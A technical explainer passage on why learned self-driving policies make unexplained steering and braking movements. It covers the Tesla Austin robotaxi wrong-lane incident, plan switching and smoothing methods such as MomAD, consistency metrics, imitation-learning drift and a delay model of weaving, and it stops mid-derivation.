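# Telling benign from harmful unexplained movements in learned self-driving systems

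## What an unexplained movement is, and when it is benign

Many self-driving cars now run on a single learned model, called the *driving policy*, that turns camera images and other sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Sometimes such a car makes an *unexplained movement*, one for which the people watching can find no reason in the scene. For example, the steering wheel may wobble, or the car may slow on an empty road or hesitate at a clear junction. The movement may be a harmless quirk or come from a fault that causes a crash on another road, and a passenger usually cannot tell which.

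One well-documented example is from Austin, Texas, where Tesla opened a small paid robotaxi service to invited riders on 22 June 2025. About seven minutes into one ride, a Model Y with nobody in the driver's seat pulled into a left-turn lane with its left indicator on. The steering wheel wobbled, and instead of turning, the car drove straight across the junction into a lane for oncoming traffic. The driver behind honked. The car was in the wrong lane for about 6 seconds according to Reuters, in *Tesla's robotaxi peppered with driving mistakes in Texas tests* (2025), or 10 seconds according to an Associated Press report that Euronews published as *Videos show Elon Musk's driverless 'Robotaxis' on wrong side of street* (2025).

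The two agencies also disagree about the order of events. Reuters reports that the wheel wobbled before the car went straight on, while the AP reports that it jerked back and forth once the car was already in the opposing lane. The order matters for identifying the cause, because a wobble after the crossing could be a correction. Timothy B. Lee, who watched more than 16 hours of Austin footage for Understanding AI's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis*, places the jerking before the crossing. He also reports that the blue ribbon on the car's display, which shows the intended path, jumped between turning left and going straight. This may have been plan switching, in which a policy moves back and forth between candidate paths because it selects a path anew at each time step.

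The passenger, a money manager named Rob Maurer, posted the video and said in his commentary that no vehicles were in sight, "so this wasn't a safety issue". A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor, and other staff watched remotely. Engadget's *Tesla's first robotaxi rides are already running into a few bumps* (2025) reports that the monitor did not appear to do anything, but could not establish whether the car recovered by itself or with remote help.

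The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, does not approve vehicle technology before it goes on the road but investigates possible defects afterwards, according to its statement in Carrier Management (2025). It contacted Tesla the day after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported. On 1 July it emailed Tesla to arrange a ride in one of the cars and to ask about the size of the fleet and the use of remote operators, according to Claims Journal's *US Auto Safety Regulator Sought Tesla Robotaxi Ride Last Month* (2025). Tesla answered in meetings around the end of that month but requested confidential treatment for the whole answer, so the public record of it is a one-paragraph memo, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). NHTSA has since moved the investigation that included these questions to a more advanced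 stage because of crashes in glare and airborne dust, not because of the Austin wobble. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published a cause for the wobble.

### How a learned policy produces a movement

For about two decades, most developers built self-driving software as a chain of separate modules. One module detected lanes, cars and traffic lights, another predicted where other road users would go, and a planner, often with many hand-written rules, chose a path. If a car went straight on from a left-turn lane, an engineer could inspect what each module had passed to the next to see whether, for example, the lane detector had missed the arrow on the road or a planning rule had overridden it.

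*End-to-end driving* replaces the chain with one model, trained as a whole. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a program that takes in raw sensor data and outputs a plan, low-level control actions, or both. Tesla made the change in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) replaced thousands of lines of rule-based C++ with a single neural network, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). The British company Wayve also takes this approach. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed with a Sequoia Capital interviewer that "sensor inputs, motion output, gigantic neural net in the middle" was a correct description of its system at a very simple level.

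While the car drives, the policy runs in a loop. The network combines new camera images with the last stretch of video, the car's speed and the route, and computes an output. The car moves a little, which changes the next images, and the network computes again, many times a second. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), said that thirty seconds of driving can amount to some two billion input tokens (small pieces of data), from which the network produces roughly two: the next steering value and the next acceleration.

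Some policies output those controls directly. Others output a path, a series of points extending a few seconds ahead, which a separate controller turns into steering. Chen and colleagues note that predicting controls step by step can produce discontinuous manoeuvres. Predicting a path helps because it extends further ahead. Still, unless the developers link each output to the next, a path computed now may not match the one computed a moment ago.

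The policy gets its habits mainly from *imitation learning*, which means training on recordings of human driving. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the training data is a large set of recorded situations *s*, each paired with the action *a* that the human driver took. The policy, with adjustable weights θ, computes its own action π_θ(*s*). A loss function ℓ measures the gap between the two actions, and training adjusts θ to minimise the average of ℓ(π_θ(*s*), *a*). This is a cheap and effective way to get smooth, human-looking driving. But the recordings show only what the driver did, not why, so a drift to the left gives the same training signal whether the driver was avoiding a pothole or sneezing.

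Imitation is also weakest where there is little data. Lee cites a 2022 paper in which Waymo researchers found that policies trained only by imitation drive well in common situations but make more mistakes in rare or dangerous ones. Developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives (often in simulation) and earns reward for outcomes such as wider safety margins, smoother motion and fewer human interventions. Such a reward should discourage a wobbling wheel, but like imitation, it leaves no written reason for the policy's movements.

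Nobody can read the software to find out why the wheel wobbled, because the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the same code runs whether the car is turning left or waiting for geese. What the car does depends on the incoming images and an enormous number of weights that training has set together. Elluswamy said Tesla's older modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but the company could not write down in code how people actually want a car to drive.

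His example is directly relevant to Austin. A car meets a large puddle on a two-way road and, because the oncoming lane is visibly clear, uses that lane to drive round it. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would forbid this, but most human drivers would do it. Entering an oncoming lane therefore does not prove a fault by itself, because it is sometimes the right action.

Engineers can partly inspect an end-to-end model. Elluswamy described prompting the same network to output traffic lights, road boundaries and nearby objects, or a plain-language explanation of a decision, and said that Tesla uses these outputs for debugging. But they come from the same training, and engineers have to check them like any other output. Tesla has access to them, but the passenger does not.

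### Who is watching, and what they can do

A *supervisor* is a person responsible for watching the system and stepping in. In a *takeover*, the supervisor replaces the system's control with their own. How well a supervisor can understand a strange movement depends a good deal on where they sit.

The most common supervisor is a car owner. Tesla classes the FSD it sells to the public as Level 2 automation, so the owner is legally the driver and must watch the road at all times. The owner can see the traffic, feel the car and steering wheel move, and steer or brake at once. Nebot and Berrio Perez tell such drivers to be ready to take control instantly if the system hesitates or behaves unexpectedly. Read literally, this advice makes every unexplained movement a reason to take over. But the owner may have little time to do so. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD")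 is engaged* (2025), which opened a separate investigation into owners' cars, describes reports of cars changing into an opposing lane with little notice or opportunity to intervene.

A company's safety operator rides in the car during tests or passenger trips. An operator in the driver's seat has the same controls as an owner. The Austin monitors sat on the passenger side, with no wheel or pedals, but had "emergency stop" and "pull over" commands within reach, according to Wccftech's *Watch As A Tesla Robotaxi Repeatedly Tries To Swerve*. Those commands are enough for some hazards. One Austin monitor stopped the car when a delivery truck ahead began to back up. They work poorly when the car is in the wrong lane, because stopping leaves it in the path of approaching traffic. A monitor who wants to steer has to change seats. Futurism's *The "Robo" Is Silent* describes a monitor who got out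 of a stopped robotaxi and climbed in behind the wheel so that the car could make a left turn.

Remote operators see what the cameras and data link provide, and their powers differ from company to company. Waymo says its remote staff offer high-level guidance and never drive the car in real time. Tesla advertised for an engineer to build a virtual-reality rig that would let operators "remotely perform complex and intricate tasks", and Lee could not determine whether this included driving. Six weeks before the launch, NHTSA asked in its *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) about the limits of remote control and the duties of in-car and remote staff. If a remote operator steered the Austin car back into its lane, the policy did not produce the recovery, and outsiders who study the video to learn how the policy behaves are partly studying a person's driving.

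Nearly everything the public knows about the Austin launch comes from videos filmed by passengers, but passengers don't supervise the cars. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that Tesla has since begun commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercab passengers couldn't see a steering wobble like the one Maurer filmed unless it moved the car, and nobody on board could take over the steering.

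### Two tests of "benign"

Maurer judged his ride by the traffic around it. This is a fair way to judge whether a movement was safe at the time, but it leaves out the cause. A movement is benign only if it did not raise the risk of a crash where it happened and its cause would not raise that risk anywhere else the car may drive.

The Austin evidence on the first claim is fairly good and mostly favourable. The opposing lane was empty, and Lee, who has no stake in Tesla's reputation, also saw no serious risk of a collision. Maurer's own account has a small weakness, because in the fuller quotation printed by Fortune he added that "we did get honked at by the car that was behind us". At least one other vehicle was therefore present, and its driver had reason to expect a left turn. The movement added some risk from behind and very little from ahead.

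The second claim depends on whether the car entered the opposing lane because it was empty. If the policy crosses into an opposing lane only when nothing is coming, as in Elluswamy's puddle example, the manoeuvre was clumsy and illegal but much less alarming than it looked. If oncoming traffic played no part in the output, the car would have done the same thing in front of a truck. One video of an empty lane is equally consistent with both explanations, so someone has to run the same scene again with traffic in it to tell which is right. Elluswamy has described a simulator that comes close to this, in which Tesla's engineers replay old failures with a newer network and can make a recorded vehicle that kept to its own lane cut across the car's path.

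Outsiders can at least look for similar movements elsewhere. When NHTSA opened its investigation into owners' cars in October 2025, it listed 18 complaints, 2 media reports and 2 reports under the federal crash-reporting order in which a Tesla on FSD allegedly entered opposing lanes, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. It listed another 6 complaints, 1 media report and 4 crash-order reports of cars allegedly going straight on from a turn-only lane or turning from a through lane. These reports make it harder to claim that the Austin movement was a one-off with no bearing on safety, but they are only weak evidence of a shared cause, because two quite different designs have produced much the same movement. Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 partly because they could go straight on from certain turn-only lanes, and those cars ran the older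 software that still contained hand-written rules. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists the cause as "NR", not reported.

Together, the two tests give four cases. The table's rows are based on what people saw. Its columns are based on a supposed cause, so each example includes an "if".

| | Cause would not raise the risk elsewhere | Cause would raise the risk elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
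| **Movement did not raise the risk here** | The steering wheel turns while the car waits at a red light, then straightens. Benign, if the cause acts only at a standstill. | The Austin car enters an empty opposing lane, if it would also have entered a busy one. |
| **Movement raised the risk here** | Cars run the red light at one particular junction, if something peculiar to that junction is to blame. | A car brakes hard while driving towards the sun, if glare blinded its cameras. |

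The red-light example is anecdotal. Owners describe it on forums, in one case as nearly a full turn of the wheel with the kerb close by, but no one has published measurements. It is a good candidate for the benign cell because turning the wheel of a stationary car does not move the car. The same steering command at 40 miles an hour would be an emergency, so the movement is benign only if its cause acts only when the car is stopped.

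The junction is a real one in Joppa, Maryland, where several of the red-light incidents in NHTSA's file took place. The agency understands that Tesla has since taken action to address the problem there. If the layout of the signals there caused the problem, a local fix is enough. There is reason to doubt this, since NHTSA was looking at 18 complaints and 6 crash-order reports of cars running red lights, and it did not attribute them all to Joppa. A developer can use the second test to judge whether fixing one place is enough.

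Phantom braking, which is sudden slowing with nothing ahead to justify it, can fall in any of the four cells. Lee saw a robotaxi brake hard while driving towards the sun and suggested that the light may have briefly blinded it. Such braking is an immediate risk if another car is following, and the same conditions occur on many roads.

A clean early record does not settle the second test either. Lee estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had covered fewer than 10,000 miles in roughly their first two weeks. A fault that causes one crash every 100,000 miles on average would be serious in a large fleet, but the chance of it causing any crash in 10,000 miles is only about one in ten.

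The developer holds most of the evidence needed to fill in the columns. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each alleged crash in owners' cars, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It also asked how the system had classified the signals and lane markings, which movement and target lane it had planned, what it had shown the driver, and what the driver did. For the Austin ride, the public has a passenger's video and a blue ribbon jumping about on a screen.

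## How a policy switches between plans

A driver who comes up behind a slow cyclist can wait or pull out to pass, and either may be good driving. Recordings of human driving contain both choices, sometimes after almost identical camera images, so a policy trained on them has to handle situations with more than one right answer. *MeanFuser* (2026) describes a planner that proposes several paths at once. In one scene, one path stays in lane and another moves to the lane on the left. In another scene, the proposed speeds range from 3.45 to 9.11 metres per second.

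Developers build policies for such situations in two main ways. Some policies output a single path, which may be an average of the options. Others score several paths and follow the best one, but may jump between them.

Averaging comes from how the policy is trained. If the loss is the squared difference between the policy's steering and the human's, the output with the lowest average loss is the mean of the humans' steering. For example, if half the recorded drivers passed a tree by steering 10 degrees left and half by steering 10 degrees right, the mean is zero, and the policy drives straight into the tree.

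In *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, Baliesnyi, Tampuu and Matiisen illustrate the problem with a tree. They also saw a mild form of it in a real car at the University of Tartu in Estonia, where their single-output model tended to swerve slightly towards side roads as it passed them. They attributed the small size of the swerves to the training data, in which drivers rarely turned off. But they trained the model to minimise absolute error, for which the best output is the median, and the median of mostly straight driving is straight. Something else probably contributed to the swerves, perhaps that networks tend to respond gradually to gradual changes in the image.

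A policy can jump between plans because it constantly replans. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the car carries out only the first command from each plan before the policy makes a new one. By default, the new plan doesn't have to match the previous one.

### One second at a junction

Suppose a policy at a junction scores "left" at 0.51 and "straight" at 0.49, and chooses again ten times a second. Small changes in the image, such as a shadow or slight blur, shift the scores each time. If the gap between the scores varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, as large as the gap itself, "straight" scores higher about 16% of the time. The plan then changes two or three times a second on average.

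Say that the left turn needs 90 degrees of steering wheel, going straight needs none, and the steering motor can move the wheel at most 20 degrees between one choice and the next. One second might look like this:

| Choice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | left | left | left | straight | left | left | left | left | left | straight |
| Wheel angle | 20° | 40° | 60° | 40° | 60° | 80° | 90° | 90° | 90° | 70° |

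A passenger sees the wheel turn left, jerk back, turn left again and start to jerk back once more. The car still makes the turn, slightly late, because each change lasts only a tenth of a second and the motor cannot keep up with it.

Slower noise is worse because the steering has time to follow it. Consecutive camera images are very similar, so whatever favours "straight" in one image will often favour it in the next. If "straight" stays ahead for half a second, the motor can bring the wheel from 90 degrees back to the centre, and the car leaves the turn. By then the car is further into the junction, the images have changed, and the scores may settle on either plan. Something like this may have happened to the Austin robotaxi, whose displayed path jumped between left and straight before the car went straight on.

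A policy that averaged the two options would hold the wheel steady at about 46 degrees, but the car would head for the corner between the two roads.

The noise can come from the planner as well as the camera. Some planners generate each path by starting from random numbers and refining them. *SEAM* (2026), which is about robot arms, points out that successive plans start from separate random draws, so they can be incompatible even when the observations are similar. A driving policy built this way could switch plans even if the camera image didn't change.

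The simplest remedy is to favour the plan already in use. In *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024) did this for a small robot driving among pedestrians. Their planner, which uses optimisation and is not a learned policy, gives each candidate path a cost, multiplies the cost of the previously chosen option by a constant *c* between 0 and 1, and then picks the path with the lowest cost. They set *c* to 0.75, where 1 would give the old plan no advantage and 0 would stop the robot from ever switching. If cost is one minus the score in the junction example, the cost of "left" drops from 0.49 to about 0.37 once the policy has chosen it. The policy would then switch to "straight" only if the cost of "straight" fell from 0.51 to below 0.37, which noise of this size would almost never cause. *SHINE* (2024) uses a similar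 weight to stop a robot in a crowd from switching back and forth between ways round people.

### MomAD: letting the old plan influence the new one

Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, built a softer preference into MomAD (Momentum-Aware Driving), a learned driving policy. Its main version extends an earlier policy, SparseDrive, and works with 18 candidate paths at each step, six for each route command (left, right and straight). Each path has a point every half second and runs three or six seconds ahead.

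MomAD first puts the old and new paths in the same coordinates. The previous plan started from the car's earlier position, and the car has since moved and perhaps turned. MomAD corrects for this by shifting and rotating the new candidate paths into the earlier frame.

It then measures how far each candidate is from the old path, using the Hausdorff distance. For every point on path *A*, find the nearest point on path *B*, and keep the largest of these distances. Do the same from *B* to *A*, and take the larger of the two results:

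d_H(*A*, *B*) = max( max_{a∈A} min_{b∈B} ‖a − b‖ , max_{b∈B} min_{a∈A} ‖b − a‖ )

The Hausdorff distance between two paths measures only their worst mismatch. If the paths run together for 20 metres and then fork, their average gap is small but their Hausdorff distance is large, which makes the measure useful when the fork is the important difference. MomAD selects the candidate with the smallest Hausdorff distance to the old path.

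The last step uses the policy's past planning queries. A planning query is a list of numbers inside the network from which it produces one candidate path. MomAD takes the selected candidate's query and mixes in the queries from the previous planning step, each scaled by its old score. The network uses the result to generate new candidates and scores, and the car follows the highest-scoring candidate. The old plan therefore influences the new scores, but MomAD can still switch plans.

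During training, Song and colleagues also added random noise to the network's internal description of nearby objects and lane markings, so that a flickering detection would disturb the plan less. A moderate amount of noise helped, but three times as much raised the average collision rate on the ordinary test set from 0.09% to 0.22%.

To measure steadiness they introduced Trajectory Prediction Consistency, or TPC:

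TPC = (1 / N_T) · √( Σ (T_t − T_{t−1})² · M )

Here T_t is the path predicted now and T_{t−1} is the path predicted one step earlier, in the same coordinates. The mask *M* removes the times that only one path covers, and N_T is the number of recorded paths in the test set. Lower values mean steadier plans. The printed formula divides outside the square root, which is a little odd because, if the sum runs over the whole test set, the result would shrink as the set grew. The published values are in metres and make more sense as a typical gap between successive plans, so a TPC of 2 would mean that successive plans place the car about 2 metres apart.

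Most of nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, is straight road, so this comparison uses 17 scenes with turns, containing 680 samples. For plans six seconds ahead, TPC was 2.90 metres with SparseDrive and 1.93 metres with MomAD, about a third lower. TPC doesn't capture a plan that flips and flips back between two labelled samples, which are half a second apart.

The paper's abstract also reports 26% fewer collisions, but its results table shows a relative drop of about 10%. The six-second collision rate fell from 2.57% to 2.31%, or 0.26 of a percentage point. If each sample counts once, the difference is about two plans out of 680. The tests were also open-loop, meaning no car drove the plans. A "collision" meant that a planned path overlapped a place where another road user later was.

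The closed-loop test used 220 simulated routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark. Adding MomAD to VAD, an older policy, raised its success rate from 15.00% to 17.44%. The abstract reports this as a 16.3% relative improvement, which is about five more routes. Part of the gain comes from proposing several paths, since a version of VAD that did so without MomAD reached 15.91%. Adding MomAD to SparseDrive raised its success rate from 16.71% to 18.11%. Steadier planning seems to have helped a little, but both policies still failed on more than four in five routes.

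### Measuring the steering itself

TPC compares plans and does not measure the steering that passengers feel. In *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals*, Kim and Kong (2026) measured both the plans and the steering in a simulator. Their measures included steering jerk, which reflects how abruptly the steering commands change.

SC-IMM (a scene-conditioned interacting multiple model) smooths the driving data used to train a policy. The policy learned from a rule-based program that drove jerkily, so it was given a smoothed version to copy alongside the original. SC-IMM reduces each recorded path to five numbers, three for its shape and one each for speed and acceleration. Five filters then run in parallel, for cruising, turning, slowing, avoiding and recovering. Each filter predicts how the numbers should change in its kind of driving,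 and SC-IMM blends the predictions according to how well each fits the recording. Cues such as a turn command or a pedestrian ahead also shift the blend. The filters don't run while the policy is driving.

On 100 routes of about 300 metres each, steering jerk fell from 19.11 to 16.13 (16%), and variation in the curvature of successive paths fell by a third. Collisions fell from 5.06 to 1.91 per kilometre, which is still about one every half kilometre. Better training targets probably made the steering steadier and reduced collisions, without one causing the other. In an intermediate version with the filters but no scene cues, collisions had already dropped to 2.04 per kilometre, while steering jerk had only fallen to 17.84. Adding the cues then reduced jerk by more than the filters had, but prevented hardly any more collisions.

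The Tartu researchers tested a real car, a Lexus, on a narrow gravel rally track. They measured smoothness with *whiteness*:

W = √( (1/D) · Σ (δP_i / δt)² )

δP_i is the change in steering angle from one decision to the next, δt is the time between decisions, and D is the number of decisions. Whiteness is thus a kind of average steering speed (the root mean square) in degrees per second, and lower is smoother. In the junction example above, the wheel has a whiteness of 170. A clean left turn with the same motor would have 130, since whiteness also counts the steering that the road requires. Comparisons therefore only mean much on the same road. The commands in that example, which jump between 0 and 90 degrees, have a whiteness of 569.

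Baliesnyi and colleagues compared several kinds of output on essentially the same network. A regression model outputs one steering angle. A classification model scores 512 narrow ranges of angle, and a mixture model predicts up to five likely angles with a spread around each. An energy-based model takes the image and a candidate angle as input and rates how well they fit, repeating this for 512 candidates. The researchers also trained two smoothed versions of the energy-based model. One penalised differences between its ratings of consecutive images, and the other gave partial credit to angles close to the human driver's. The models controlled only the steering, at up to 40 km/h, and a safety driver took over when the situation seemed dangerous.

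| Steering output | Takeovers in about an hour | Whiteness of commands (°/s) | Whiteness of front wheels (°/s) | Swerves at side roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 5 | 49 | 28 | 89% |
| Energy-based | 7 | 166 | 32 | 44% |
| Classification | 9 | 211 | 46 | 44% |
| Energy-based, smoothed over time | 10 | 111 | 41 | 66% |
| Mixture | 11 | 35 | 26 | 33% |
| Energy-based, partial credit | 14 | 57 | 36 | 39% |

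The counts are small. Seven of the classification model's nine takeovers happened in one run, and the swerve rates come from three stretches of road with three passes each. The researchers also discarded each model's worst run to allow for bad weather and differences between safety drivers.

Still, regression did much better than expected from the theory of averaging. It swerved towards side roads most often, yet it needed the fewest takeovers and had nearly the smoothest steering. Baliesnyi and colleagues think this is because following a road rarely offers a real choice of direction. Most of the track had only one sensible steering angle, so a model gained little from being able to represent several. The models might rank differently on a city route with many junctions.

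Smoothing the energy-based model cut the whiteness of the commands by a third in one version and two thirds in the other, but the front wheels moved no more smoothly and takeovers went up. The researchers explain that the steering mechanism already filters out very fast changes. The remaining variation was slower, over periods longer than the 33 milliseconds between the images they had smoothed. This is the same difference as between fast and slow noise at the junction. A person watching the steering wheel therefore sees less switching than a developer who reads the commands, so a still wheel is weak evidence that the plan is stable.

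### What a steady plan shows

TPC and whiteness compare a policy's output with its own earlier output, so neither can show that the plan was right. The averaging policy that holds the wheel at 46 degrees would score very well on both.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Not All History Helps*, found a less artificial case in the nuScenes recordings. MomAD's planned path was close to the human driver's for the first three seconds. After that it continued an outdated plan, and at six seconds it overlapped another vehicle. They trace this to how MomAD mixes in its past queries. The weights on the old queries always add up to one, so the network can weight one old query more than another but has no explicit way to reject them all. When the car has to brake or starts moving again, the previous speed still feeds into the new plan.

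A change of route command causes similar trouble. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using past plans in MomAD's successor. With no memory of past plans, the average collision rate over six seconds was 0.92%. Adding the old queries without filtering them raised it to 1.01%. The rate fell to 0.76% when the policy used only past plans that followed the same command, came from an unbroken sequence of images and had a similar shape.

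The overall results also show that steadier plans are not always safer. On the full nuScenes test set, MomAD's three-second plans were more consistent than SparseDrive's (a TPC of 0.78 metres against 0.85), but their collision rate was slightly higher (0.22% against 0.18%). Liu and colleagues tested their own policy on 189 moments when the car was stopping, restarting or changing speed. Its average collision rate was about half of MomAD's (1.49% against 3.08%), but its TPC was only slightly better (0.79 metres against 0.85). With so few moments, the difference is only a handful of collisions, but the two measures clearly do not change in proportion. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports a TPC of 1.04 metres at four seconds, against 1.19 for MomAD, and uses the metric to complement accuracy and collision figures, which seems the right use for it.

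The opposite mistake is to count a justified change of plan as a fault. *Online Motion Planning Over Multiple Homotopy Classes with Gaussian Process Inference* (2019) describes a simulated robot that plans to pass a moving obstacle on the right. As the obstacle closes in, a planner that only adjusts its existing path ends up in a corner, with a path that runs into the obstacle. A planner that also keeps a left-hand path in reserve switches to it and gets past. TPC would penalise the second planner for this switch, even though it avoids a crash. A runtime monitor that raises an alarm whenever successive plans differ has the same weakness.

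Some tension between reacting to new observations and staying consistent is unavoidable. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) describes it in robots that plan several actions at a time. The first action in a plan uses the newest observation, so it reacts best, while later actions keep the robot's decisions more consistent. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that driving policies need both fast local reactions and consistency with the longer route. Consistency may matter less in other tasks. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that simulated robot arms did not generally need consistency to succeed. But a robot arm that hesitates can often try again, which may not be possible for a car in the middle of a junction.

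### When switching is benign

What lies between the two paths matters most. In robotics, two paths with the same start and end are called *homotopic* if one can slide continuously into the other without touching an obstacle. de Groot and colleagues formally define this as the existence of a continuous map η from [0,1] × [0,1] into the free space C that equals the first path at one end and the second path at the other, with the start and end points fixed throughout. They include time as a dimension of C, so passing in front of a pedestrian and passing behind are different options even if the two routes look alike on a map. With *M* obstacles there can be 2^M such options, or eight for three pedestrians.

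If a policy switches back and forth between two paths 20 centimetres apart in an empty lane, the car stays on a safe path because every path between them is also safe. The passengers may notice little more than the wheel moving. But a policy that alternates between braking and driving on can endanger a car close behind, even when the lane ahead is empty.

If the two paths pass an obstacle on opposite sides, the path halfway between them goes through it. A car that keeps alternating between the two roughly follows that halfway path, so it ends up where a policy that averaged them would have taken it. De Groot and colleagues warn that frequent switching can cause collisions even if every choice was the best available at the time.

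Whether a switch is harmful also depends on how far the car is from the obstacle. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second has to move 1.5 metres sideways to clear an obstacle, and its sideways acceleration is limited to 2 metres per second squared. The manoeuvre takes 2√(1.5/2), or about 1.7 seconds, in which the car covers about 17 metres. If the policy switches plans 60 metres away, it has plenty of time to settle on one, but at 15 metres the car may not have room to finish the manoeuvre on either side.

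Roads need a stricter test than open ground for whether two paths follow the same plan, because lane markings matter even though they are not obstacles. A test that considered only solid objects would treat staying in lane and crossing a double yellow line into an empty opposing lane as the same plan. The formal definition also does not apply directly to turning left and going straight at a junction, because those paths have different end points. De Groot and colleagues note that on structured roads a planner can use the lane layout to tell such options apart. For a car, then, two paths count as different plans if they lead to different lanes or exits, or if they pass another road user on different sides or in a different order.

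Even a harmless switch between nearly identical paths may have a dangerous cause, because a policy that chooses afresh at every step also does so where the paths diverge, such as at junctions and obstacles. The switching is benign only if the policy reliably settles on one path at those places while there is still room to complete it. A developer can check this by running the policy through them in simulation and recording when it scores one path clearly above the others.

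## How delay and small errors become a steering oscillation

A car can weave even when its policy keeps to one plan. Suppose a small error leaves the car slightly left of the lane centre. The policy steers right, but the steering takes effect after a delay, so the car crosses the centre and the policy has to steer left. If the delay is long enough, the swings from side to side continue or grow.

### Why a copied policy drifts

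Human drivers spend most of their time near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few recoveries from a bad position. A driver who is 10 centimetres left of centre on a long, straight motorway will most likely carry straight on, because 10 centimetres doesn't matter. A policy trained to predict the most likely human path will therefore do the same. It won't steer back until the car is so far out that human drivers would have reacted, and it was trained on few examples of those recoveries.

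In a typical car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a steady error of a twentieth of a degree at the steering wheel moves the car about 0.9 metres sideways in ten seconds. That is enough to put a 1.8-metre-wide car over the line if it started in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane.

comma.ai, a US company that sells a device for adding driver assistance to ordinary cars, ran into this problem with its first design. Its founder, George Hotz, describes it under his online name, geohot, in *Imitation Learning*. The model predicted a steering angle from each camera image, and a simple controller turned the wheel to that angle. The car could not even drive straight on a motorway. After perhaps 10 seconds it had drifted to one side of the lane.

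According to Hotz, every prediction has some error, ε. On the road, each error moves the car and therefore changes the next camera image, which doesn't happen when engineers test the model on recorded video. The car's distance from the human's path depends on the running total ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + …, and in practice the errors usually lean the same way, so the total keeps growing. Even independent errors would add up without limit, as in a random walk. The car stays in its lane only if later steering cancels earlier errors, which requires the model to have some estimate of how far off it already is.

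A later comma.ai model output a path instead of a steering angle. Its paths mostly matched where the human had driven, but a simulated car that followed them didn't hold the lane. When the engineers added steering lag and wind to the simulation, the car drove much worse. A developer who had only compared the predicted paths with the human ones would have missed these failures.

Researchers call the underlying problem *distribution shift*. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a policy learns to respond to situations that a human driver caused, but on the road it has to handle those caused by its own driving.

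### Training a policy to recover

An early remedy was to push the car off course on purpose while a human was driving. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) did this in a simulator by adding a slowly changing error to the steering. The car drifted, and the driver corrected it. The researchers trained the policy on the driver's corrections but left out the added error, which gave the policy examples of recovery without teaching it to swerve.

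Only about 12 minutes of the two hours of recordings contained these disturbances. Training with them raised the share of trials in which the policy reached its destination from 56% to 88% in the simulated town used for training, and from 22% to 64% in a new town. On a real truck at one-fifth scale, it reduced the average number of human interventions on a route from 8.67 to 0.67.

During recording, the human driver's commands passed through the same computer on the truck that would later run the policy. The training data therefore contained a delay similar to the one the policy would face, and the driver had already compensated for it.

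Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues note in their survey that deliberately disturbing a full-sized car in traffic may be too dangerous. One alternative is to shift the camera images sideways, so that the car appears to have drifted, and pair them with steering that would bring it back.

comma.ai took this approach in a simulator built from real driving video. The simulator moved the car around and altered the images to match, while the training target remained the path that the human had driven. If the simulated car was 10 centimetres to the left, the correct path now led back to the centre.

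The first version worked only in simulation. The simulator warped an image to make the car look displaced, but left it unchanged when the car was on the human's path. The policy could therefore infer the car's position from the warping instead of from the road. Real camera images have no such warping, so the policy always gave the output for a car already on the ideal path and never corrected a drift. comma.ai fixed this by penalising how much information the vision part of the network passed on, which removed most traces of the warping but left enough information to plan a path.

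comma.ai now uses a learned simulator, a large network that generates the camera video. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the 2026 release notes for its driving software, the company trained the current policy entirely inside this simulator. During training, the simulated car has steering lag, random steering errors and sideways disturbances, and the software's correction for lag is sometimes wrong. The company considers such noise essential for making the policy robust on real roads.

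A policy that steers back towards the centre no longer drifts off, but it forms a feedback loop with the car. Training determines how hard it steers back at each distance from the centre, and nobody has written the value down. If it steers back hard and the steering responds late, the correction can make the car weave.

### How delay turns a correction into a weave

A simple model shows how this happens. Let *y* be the car's distance from the lane centre, *y′* its sideways speed and *y″* its sideways acceleration. A car driving at speed *v* round a curve of curvature κ (one divided by the radius) accelerates sideways at *v*²κ. Suppose that the policy responds to an offset by commanding a curvature of −(k₁*y* + k₂*y′*). The first term steers the car back towards the centre. The second resists sideways movement, so the steering straightens before the car gets there. If the command takes effect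 after a total delay τ, then

y″(t) = −v² [ k₁ y(t − τ) + k₂ y′(t − τ) ]

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h, or 45 mph), with k₁ = 0.0016 and k₂ = 0.0028, the policy commands a gentle curve with a radius of 625 metres when the car is one metre off centre. Without delay, the car returns to the centre and barely overshoots.

To find the delay at which weaving never dies out, assume that *y* swings steadily back and forth at an angular frequency ω. Putting this into the equation gives one condition for the size of the swings and one for their timing:

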